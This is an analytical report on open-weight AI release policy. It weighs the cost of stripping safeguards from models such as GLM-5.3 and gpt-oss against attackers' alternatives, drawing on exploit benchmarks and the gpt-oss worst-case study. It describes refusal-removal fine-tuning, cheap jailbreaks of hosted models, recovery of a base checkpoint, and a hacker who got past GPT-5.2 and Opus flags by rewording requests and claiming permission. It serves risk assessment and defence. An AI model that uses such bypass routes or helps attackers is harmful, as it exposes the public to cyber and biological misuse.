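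Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported, but trained it further in longer and more varied task environments. A jump in dangerous ability can therefore come from a few months of extra training, so defenders can't rely on a new generation of base model as a warning.

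Three sets of tests disagree about how far GLM-5.3 had caught up:

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | 100 tasks on other open-source software, full control of the program | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
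| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best American model: 44.4% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a separate test |

Vonk gives the figures from Anthropic and CAISI. Those from Irregular, an AI security company, come from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and looked at every attempt, whereas CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts at each task. Anthropic's result is also imprecise, since a gap of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance.

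The choice of comparison matters more. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models in September. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 61.1%, close to the 57.2% it gave Mythos Preview in July, although it may not have scored the two rounds in the same way. So GLM-5.3 could have roughly matched the best model of April and still been about four months behind the best of September, as CAISI estimated. Anthropic's comparison is more useful to defenders who had been preparing for Mythos Preview, because the level of ability that worried Anthropic in April was now available to download.

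Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight rivals are dangerous. But CAISI's results support Anthropic's central finding that GLM-5.3 is far better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, which had scored zero on Anthropic's second test.

### What GLM-5.3's safeguards added

GLM-5.3's safeguards added very little time. According to Vonk, Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours, or roughly $4,400 of computing, to remove the model's refusals. Anthropic estimates that a team that has done such work before would need about 600 chip-hours, which is the source of the $1,200 figure given earlier. Afterwards, GLM-5.3 refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

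Even $4,400 is less than half of the $10,000 budget used above. To keep removal out of reach for six months of an actor with $10,000, it would have had to cost $11,800 at the slower rate and $20,500 at the faster. That is about three to seventeen times the actual cost, depending on the rate and on whose estimate is right. A six-month target in cybersecurity is therefore much closer to being met than the three-year target discussed above.

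But making the model's refusals harder to remove would not have been enough to delay misuse, because the model already helped with much of the dangerous work. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. CAISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks.

### Whether defenders used the time

Defenders used the months after April to find vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 in critical software. Z.ai says its own models have found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 that it classes as high or critical severity, according to Axios.

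After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix, the software's maintainers have to release it, and users have to install it before they are protected. Each step takes time, and in the meantime the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

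If defenders publish thousands of fixes just before a capable open-weight model is released, they also give its users thousands of clues to flaws in systems that haven't been updated. It is safer to finish distributing the fixes before the weights are released, so the window should be long enough for defenders to install the fixes as well as find the flaws.

There were also plenty of flaws left to find. In one session Vonk describes, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of attention from an Anthropic researcher. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, a smaller version of the model built an attack from a known Chrome flaw in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

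These results show that the risk window was still open when GLM-5.3's weights came out, despite almost five months of preparation. The preparation did leave attackers in September with fewer flaws to choose from, because defenders had fixed at least some of the 10,000. A good measure of this benefit would be what share of the flaws found by a newly released open-weight model had already been fixed, but none of these tests measured it.

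### How much time the lag of open models provides

The delay between a closed model and an open-weight model of equal ability gives defenders some time, even if nobody plans it. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on 70 tasks, each testing one cybersecurity skill, and nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it used only a few.

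Most open-weight models that AISI tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models, so the lag seems to have shrunk. But estimates vary with the method. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of cybersecurity benchmarks to estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models, while CAISI estimates about four months for the same model. Defenders should plan for the shorter lag to be ready in time.

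AISI also cautioned that it couldn't predict from its GLM-5.2 results whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jump in ability it had seen in April in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had done so by the end of August. A jump at the frontier may therefore give defenders no more warning than gradual improvement.

A safeguard adds to this lag only for as long as it holds. An uncensored version of GLM-5.3 was on sale within about three days, so the safeguards added at most a few days to a lag of nearly five months. Most of the preparation time came from Anthropic's decision to restrict its model and from the time Z.ai needed to catch up.

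The lag also helps only defenders who have access to the leading closed models. A large software company in Project Glasswing could start preparing in April, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program might not get comparable help until an open-weight model appeared, and attackers could use that model from the same day.

### Why biology needs longer than cybersecurity

How long a safeguard needs to last depends on how long defences take to put in place. In cybersecurity, a skilled team can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, and the same model that finds a flaw can help write the fix. Distributing the fix takes longer. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the flaw, and some hospital equipment and industrial machinery runs for years without updates. A few months of protection can therefore help a lot with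 browsers and phones, but much less with old machines that nobody maintains.

Biological defences usually take years to build. The first COVID-19 vaccines became available about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and producing enough for everyone took longer. Defences that work against many pathogens, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, need money, factories and often new laws. A model that finds a software flaw has already done part of the work of fixing it, but one that helps someone create a pathogen doesn't also provide a vaccine.

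Attackers' budgets also differ. A tampering cost of $10,000 is unlikely to deter someone who can pay for a laboratory, materials and a way of spreading a pathogen. For a safeguard to last five years against an attacker with $50,000, the removal cost would need to be about $269,000 at the slower rate and $65 million at the faster. The second figure is more than many models cost to train, so at that rate no safeguard on a smaller model could last five years against such an attacker.

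Developers have a more durable safeguard for biology, where filtering seems to work best, than for cybersecurity, where they have mostly refusals. But the safeguard for biology also needs to last several times as long as the short delay needed in cybersecurity.

It is also easier to check whether the time was well spent when the threat is to software. Companies can count the flaws they have fixed and the users who have installed the updates. Progress against an unknown pathogen is much harder to measure, and if nobody is building defences, the safeguard only postpones the risk. A developer who hopes to buy time for biological defences should therefore name the specific ones, such as DNA screening in the main supplier countries, and find out when they will be ready.

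### Holding the weights back instead

A developer can also gain time by delaying publication of the weights. For now this is much more reliable than a safeguard. While the weights stay on the developer's computers, outsiders can't fine-tune them without stealing them, so a two-week delay lasts two weeks whatever an attacker's budget.

A safeguard could in principle buy as much time as the nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The cost of removing it would have to stay above the budget of the strongest likely sharer for that long. If that sharer has $50,000, removal would initially need to cost $57,000 at the slower rate and $88,000 at the faster. These figures are well below those for three or five years, but they are still between 13 and 73 times what it cost to remove GLM-5.3's refusals.

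The delays gained by withholding a model's weights and by safeguarding them can overlap, because removing a safeguard gets cheaper even while the weights are private. Suppose the cost of removal will fall to $10,000 next June. An actor with $10,000 has to wait until June whether the developer publishes the weights in January or in March, so withholding them until March doesn't delay that actor any further. It would still delay anyone who could afford the removal in January, and it would give attackers less time to study the model. If the safeguard is weaker, more of the total delay has to come from withholding the weights.

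A developer can hold back a model's weights and still let people use the model. In a staged release such as Z.ai's, the developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights last. Z.ai also said that only verified users would have access to GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions, as Baptista and Chen reported. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws.

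The developer can reverse any stage before the last. If partners find that the safeguards are easy to defeat, or that the model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can stop and repair the safeguards. But restrictions on functions reserved for verified users end when the weights are released.

Z.ai's two weeks were too short to prepare in, at less than a sixth of the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. Z.ai might have achieved more by using the time to give fixes to the maintainers of widely used software instead of strengthening safeguards that failed within days.

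Holding weights back also keeps them from defenders. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools instead of depending on a few closed providers. Hugging Face had needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its systems. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers. Withholding weights for a long time therefore protects the public only if enough defenders have access in the meantime, and it is much less effective if another developer releases an equally capable model.

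A developer could release a model once certain defences are in place, instead of on a fixed date. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer might wait until the makers of the most widely used programs have had access to it for 90 days and most of their users have installed fixes for the serious flaws found. The developer would also need to set a deadline, so that one slow software maker couldn't block the release forever, and decide in advance what to do if a comparable open-weight model appears first.

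## Comparing removal with the attacker's easiest alternative

A safeguard that lasts only days may still be enough if attackers already have an easier way to get the same help. If another model can write a working exploit for $100, nobody needs to spend $1,200 removing the refusals of a new one. In the cost model, this condition is C ≥ A, where C is the cost of removing the safeguard and A is the cost of the alternative. To test it, a developer lists the alternatives, gives each one the same harmful task it gives the safeguarded model, works out the cost of a successful result, and compares the cheapest with C.

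### Listing and pricing the alternatives

| Alternative | What the attacker pays for | What can make it a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable model without safeguards | Chips or a hosted service | It may be weaker at the particular task |
| The same developer's base checkpoint | Training it to follow instructions | It lacks skills that the developer added later |
| The same developer's earlier version | Removing its safeguards or finding an uncensored copy | It may lack the newest abilities |
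| A closed model whose safeguards the attacker can talk round | Time spent finding a way, plus usage charges | The company can close the account or fix the weakness |
| Published literature and a search tool | Reading time | The reader has to understand and combine the material |
| A hired expert | The expert's fee | The expert may refuse or tell the police |

A is at most the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, but for most attackers at least one of these routes is far cheaper.

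An alternative counts only if it works for the same task, and one that is good enough for one task may be poor for another. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with only the internet did about as well as people who also had AI models, so a search engine was a reasonable substitute for the models of mid-2025 in that work. It was a weaker substitute for writing instructions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 54% success with AI.

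The cost of bypassing a closed model's safeguards varies widely. The research organisation FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the refusals of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 would cost an experienced team about $1,200. For any task that GLM-5.3, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can all do, using one of the two closed models was therefore cheaper in July.

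This alternative can also become more expensive, because companies can improve the safeguards on models they host. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) said that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. At $60 an hour, the rate used earlier for skilled work, the cost rose from $10 to $420. A developer who uses a closed model as the cheapest alternative in this comparison should therefore check the cost again just before release.

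The cost of hiring an expert is harder to estimate. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for comparing AI models by price, estimates it from the qualifications a task requires, the hours it takes and the usual hourly rate. The AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour. A criminal would probably have to pay more, since ordinary rates don't compensate for the risk of prison, and few biologists would help build a weapon at any price. A developer who uses ordinary rates will underestimate A and may accept a safeguard that is too weak.

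### The base checkpoint as a way round refusals

The developer has the most control over the base checkpoint, because the developer decides whether to publish it. The base checkpoint usually has no refusals to remove.

Suppose that removing a model's refusals costs $1,200, and that training its published base checkpoint to follow instructions costs $3,000. Attackers will remove the refusals. If the developer then raises the removal cost to $100,000, attackers will train the base checkpoint instead, so the better safeguard raises their cost by only $1,800. Making refusals durable is therefore largely wasted effort if the developer publishes the base checkpoint alongside the finished model.

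The base checkpoint is a better substitute for the finished model when the dangerous ability comes from pretraining than when it comes from later training. Models learn most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, so a base checkpoint probably has nearly as much knowledge of biology as the finished model. Skill at long practical tasks can come from later training. For example, GLM-5.3 is far better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, although both share a base model, so much of that ability must have come from later training. An attacker starting from the base model would have to repeat that training. An attacker who has an AI agent do it may also end up with a poor assistant. In *PostTrainBench*, the base checkpoints trained by the best agent scored less than half as well as the developers' own trained versions.

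OpenAI released its gpt-oss models only in their finished form, but within two weeks an outsider had approximated the base version of the smaller one. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) describes how Jack Morris, a doctoral student and Meta researcher, did this by training a number of parameters equal to about 0.3% of the model's total. The work took four days on eight H200 chips, or 768 chip-hours, which would cost about $3,100 at $4 per chip-hour. The new version continued text freely and gave instructions that OpenAI's version would refuse to give.

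Morris said that he had recovered the base model's behaviour "with some error", not its original weights. The recovered model kept some of OpenAI's training, so it still sometimes acted like a polite chatbot, and it reasoned less well than the finished version. For a difficult task, an attacker would probably do better with a finished model that had only its refusals removed. But the result suggests that withholding a base checkpoint adds thousands of dollars to an attacker's costs, not millions. For now this makes little difference, since refusals cost about as much or less to remove. It would matter more if refusals cost $100,000 to remove, because attackers could then save money by recovering an approximate base checkpoint, even if the developer withheld the real one.

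Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the base checkpoint never learns the material either. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their filtered models to follow instructions, so their results apply directly to models very like a base checkpoint. A developer could publish both versions of a well-filtered model without giving attackers an easier route to the missing knowledge.

Data filtering can fail, and OpenAI's apparently did. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. It found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how developers do it. They add that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed,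 which makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and another failed.

### Counting the failures

Once the developer has a price for each alternative, it has to allow for failed attempts. Erol and colleagues divide the price of one attempt, a, by its chance of success, q:

price per success = a / q

*When Success Rates Mislead*, by the security company Irregular, gives two examples from tests of a leading model. In a cryptography challenge, 1.7% of attempts succeeded and each cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. In a challenge that involved moving through a network, 4.16% succeeded but each attempt cost $40.18, so a success cost $965. Many criminals could afford either amount, although both success rates look low.

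Removing a safeguard is a single expense, after which the attacker can use the model as often as they like. The comparison therefore depends on how many successes the attacker wants. For n successes, the two routes cost:

removal: C + n × c / p

alternative: F + n × a / q

Here c is the cost of each attempt with the unlocked model, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and F is the cost of preparing the alternative.

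Suppose that removal costs $1,200, and that each attempt with the unlocked model then costs $10 and has a 20% chance of success. Including removal, one success costs $1,250 on average and ten cost $1,700. The alternative is an older uncensored model that costs $20 to set up and $2 per attempt.

| How often the older model succeeds | Its cost for one success | Cheaper route for one success | Its cost for ten successes | Cheaper route for ten successes |
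|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60 | Older model | $420 | Older model |
| 1% | $220 | Older model | $2,020 | Removal |
| 0.2% | $1,020 | Older model | $10,020 | Removal |
| 0.1% | $2,020 | Removal | $20,020 | Removal |

An attempt with the older model always costs a fifth as much, but using that model often costs more overall. In the row where it succeeds 1% of the time, C must be at least $170 for the new release to give nobody a cheaper way to a single success, and the safeguard easily meets that. For an attacker who wants ten successes, C must be at least $1,520, and the safeguard falls short. If the older model could never do the task, the release would add risk however high the removal cost was.

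These sums hold only if the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. That is usually true of an exploit, but a laboratory protocol needs a trial. If each trial costs $1,000 in time and materials, one success costs about $100,000 with the older model, at a 1% success rate, and $5,050 with the unlocked model, before counting the cost of removing its safeguard. Removal would have to cost about $95,000 before the older model became cheaper. A gap in ability that hardly matters in hacking can therefore matter a great deal in biology, so a developer should not reuse a comparison from one field in the other.

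Testers also have to decide how much to spend on each attempt. In its cyber tests, the AI Security Institute found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time it doubled the amount of text a model could process. Attempts at the largest budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If a $10 attempt succeeds 10% of the time and a $20 attempt 15%, each success costs $100 on average with the cheaper attempts and $133 with the more expensive ones. Testers who report only the highest success rate can therefore miss the cheapest way to succeed.

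Price per success is less useful when a failed attempt has consequences. Irregular points out that an attacker who fails against a single well-defended system may alert the defenders or lose the only way in, so a high chance of success on the first few attempts matters more than the price. When a model never succeeds, Irregular recommends reporting how much the testers spent before they stopped. Failure after $10,000 of attempts is much better evidence of a limit than failure after $2.

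### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss study

Developers usually present this kind of comparison as a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk relative to other technologies as well as existing models, so the comparison should also include search engines and textbooks. Nobody can measure the added harm directly, so developers compare scores on related tests. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't make even this comparison systematically.

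OpenAI did so before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find the most dangerous help a capable attacker could get from the larger model. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train an equivalent model from scratch.

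Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

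They compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and in biology also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by persuading the public version to comply.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against open-weight models |
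|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
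| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. According to Zhang, in tests of the release version, o3 scored 1.2 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice biology questions too.

The extra cybersecurity training achieved little. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which hacking puzzles did not correct. Wallace and colleagues also estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. They used a formula that allows for attempts failing for the same reason:

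chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means repeated attempts help less. With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time if α is 1, but only 10% of the time if α is 0.5. An attacker using a weak alternative can therefore need more attempts than its single-attempt success rate suggests. The estimate for gpt-oss was 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues thought that many might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code offline, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

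OpenAI based its decision on two findings. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so release was unlikely to advance the field much. It had asked three outside reviewers to check its methods, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

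The argument didn't depend on how durable the refusals were, because Wallace and colleagues had already removed them. If the unlocked model offers nothing that attackers can't get elsewhere, C can be zero. A developer who can show this doesn't need a tamper-resistant safeguard to claim that releasing the model adds no risk.

However, the evidence did show a small added risk. Gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open-weight models at finding errors in unpublished protocols. Scientists had written these protocols from their own laboratory work, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A novice is likely to need this kind of practical troubleshooting. OpenAI accepted that releasing gpt-oss might contribute a small amount of new biological capability.

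Some features of the comparison with other open-weight models exaggerated the added risk. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss specialist training and a web browser, but the other models had neither in OpenAI's own biology tests, so a determined attacker could probably have got more out of them. The comparison with o3 understated the added risk because it used a version without refusals. This assumed that an attacker could get past the public model's refusals without effort, whereas Davies's figures suggest that this takes hours in biology. The comparison with open-weight models therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion more strongly.

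The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss also depended on timing. When SecureBio ran its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the most capable open-weight model available, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's work, and they were competitive with gpt-oss in OpenAI's follow-up tests. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss before those two models, the marginal risk would have been larger.

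### What has changed since August 2025

A developer releasing a leading model today could not rely on OpenAI's comparisons. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints, although OpenAI rated four of them as easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulation the AI Security Institute had built. Open-weight models have advanced too, and an uncensored copy of GLM-5.3 is now a much better alternative than gpt-oss for someone who wants help with hacking.

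Models improved at biology within months of OpenAI's study, in which every model scored below the expert baselines for finding errors in protocols. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The tests were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but o3 is no longer a useful guide to what closed models can offer.

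As attackers' alternatives improve, each new release can pass a marginal-risk test more easily, even if it is more dangerous than any model that passed before. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter checks for models that are further behind the best closed models. This saves effort on harmless models, but because the best closed models keep improving, a model can be months behind them, as GLM-5.3 was, and still be dangerous.

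Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small increases can add up over a series of releases. One way to do this is to price the alternatives both as they stand on the day of release and as they stood on a fixed earlier date. In the earlier example, sixteen releases each made the cheapest route 10% cheaper. The last release lowered the price by about $1,000, but all sixteen together lowered it by about $40,700. If a release looks acceptable only when compared with current alternatives, earlier releases account for most of the fall in price, and the new one would make harmful help cheaper still.

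## Whether a safeguard matters when other developers use none

If attackers can already download a capable model that has no effective safeguard, a developer might ask why it should pay to protect its own. This is the weakest-link problem, in which a set of models is only as well protected as its least protected capable member.

This follows from the cost model, because one developer's removal cost is part of every other developer's alternative cost. If three models can do the same harmful task, and removing their safeguards costs C₁, C₂ and C₃, an attacker's cost is only min(C₁, C₂, C₃), so raising the highest of the three has no effect on it.

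### The argument and an example

The argument that a lone safeguard is futile has three premises:

1. Attackers use whichever capable model is easiest to misuse.
2. At least one comparable model has no effective safeguard.
3. That model will stay available.

If all three are true, protecting any other model prevents no misuse. That conclusion depends heavily on whether the models are comparable. In an invented example, three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each publish an open-weight model, and 100 people try to misuse one of the models.

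In the simple version, each model gives a 10% chance of success, and anyone who runs into a durable safeguard switches to an unprotected model. In the more realistic version, 60 people start with Ash's model, 30 with Birch's and 10 with Cedar's. Cedar's model is weaker and gives only a 5% chance of success. When people run into a safeguard, one in five gives up and the rest switch to the best unprotected model.

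| Developers with a durable safeguard | Expected successes, interchangeable models | Expected successes, unequal models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5 |
| Ash | 10 | 8.3 |
| Ash and Birch | 10 | 4.1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

If the models are interchangeable, successes don't fall until Cedar adds a safeguard too. If some models are better than others, Ash's safeguard alone prevents about one in eight successes, and adding Birch's prevents about half of the rest. But if only Cedar added a safeguard, successes would rise to 9.8, because eight of its ten users would move to a better model. These figures assume that the safeguards hold and that nobody shares an uncensored copy.

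### How readily attackers switch

Attackers don't always use the least protected model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Open-weight models such as Kimi and Qwen had weaker safeguards, and he could have used them without the risk of a company closing his account.

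But the hosted models' safeguards hardly hindered him. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted he had permission. So he may have been using the easiest models after all. Uren thinks he could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, argue that a second unprotected model adds no risk of misuse only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt that attackers always know about the riskiest model or can easily switch to it, and they think a second model is unlikely to add nothing. For instance, an attacker might use one model to find security flaws and another to write convincing messages to the victim's staff.

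Professional criminals seem to learn about new models quickly. About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Amateurs are less likely to follow such discussions, so a safeguard that only one developer uses does most to stop people with little skill and weak intent.

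### How close the substitutes are

Two models with similar overall scores can be poor substitutes for each other. One may write fluent English but clumsy Vietnamese, which matters to someone trying to deceive a Vietnamese bank clerk. A model as capable as GLM-5.3 but small enough to run on a laptop would reach many more people, so a safeguard on it would be worth having even though GLM-5.3 is available. Attackers can overcome these differences by translating the output, renting chips or paying for a hosted uncensored model. That is a small expense for an organised group, but it may be enough to put off an opportunist.

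When the strongest open-weight model is released, no other open-weight model matches it. In CAISI's tests of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored nearly twice as high as Kimi K3 had a few weeks earlier, so an attacker who wanted GLM-5.3's level of help from an open-weight model could not have used Kimi K3 instead. Attackers can't always use closed models instead either, since some of them have safeguards that testers have failed to break.

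The usual reply is that such a lead lasts only a few months. That limits what the safeguard can achieve but doesn't make it worthless:

delay gained = the shorter of (how long the safeguard holds, how long until an unprotected equal appears)

If a safeguard would hold for a year but a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards after four months, the safeguard is useful for only those four months, and the other eight months of durability are wasted. A leading developer that expects no one else to adopt safeguards should therefore aim for one that lasts about as long as its lead.

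Some harmful abilities may exist in only a few models, particularly specialised ones such as the genetic model Evo 2, though even Evo 2 had public substitutes. If only four or five developers make models with a given ability, all of them are more likely to add safeguards.

The premise that an unprotected model will stay available is the hardest to dispute, because nobody can recall published weights. But the model can become less useful to attackers. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find, although a model that can explain how to make a known pathogen doesn't become less useful in this way. An unprotected model also can't help attackers beyond its own capabilities, so the developer of a more capable model can still withhold any help the older one couldn't provide.

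### What people conclude from lax releases

Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should focus on strengthening computer security. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes restrictions for a related reason, saying that limiting access to foreign open models would not be "an effective solution" and that American ones should aim to be the best (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

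Uren's argument is strongest for routine hacking, because many models are good enough for it and a developer often can't tell a criminal's request from a security tester's. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, where fewer people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous details and society can't distribute a fix within weeks.

Others see the lax releases themselves as the problem. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, criticized Meta when it announced its new open models in August 2026, citing cases in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The essay *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of accidentally starting a pandemic. Finding another laboratory just as careless wouldn't make the first one's conduct acceptable.

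That comparison works better for accidents than for misuse. A second careless laboratory almost doubles the chance of an accident, whereas a second unprotected model may give an attacker little that the first didn't. Williams and colleagues offer a closer parallel, in which a worker falls ill after working at five asbestos mines, though exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the illness. Each owner could argue that better precautions at their mine would have made no difference, but courts in some places would hold every owner liable.

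A third group argues that open access helps defenders more than attackers. The industry letter published by Microsoft made this case, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack supports it. In *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, a security researcher told Axios that restricting the best American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks. This is a serious objection to strong safeguards in cybersecurity, because they can block the same work for attackers and defenders. It is weaker in biology, since a hospital's security team loses nothing if its model is poor at virology.

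In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that people will use open models and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. Better American models might win over ordinary users and companies. But attackers could still choose the least protected model, so the American models would reduce misuse only if they led other developers to raise their standards.

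### How risk rises when no single release is at fault

A developer who accepts the weakest-link argument will judge each release against what is already available. Each release that adds a little to what is available then raises the baseline for the next one, and nobody can recall the weights to lower it again.

Suppose a rule lets each release score up to d points higher than the best existing open model on a test of dangerous ability. If N developers each publish m models a year, the most the top score can rise in a year is:

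N × m × d

If five developers each publish three models a year, and each model may exceed the previous top score by two points, they could raise the top score by 30 points in a year. Halving the permitted increase to one point wouldn't slow them down if each published six models instead. *Marginal risk is BS* also objects that developers can keep every increase small without slowing down, and that the total grows faster when more developers are adding to it.

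The essay also concedes that adding up each developer's risk can overstate the total, because the harms overlap. Once attackers have one capable model, another just like it adds less risk. But the ratchet also raises the level of ability available to attackers, and the overlap doesn't offset that increase.

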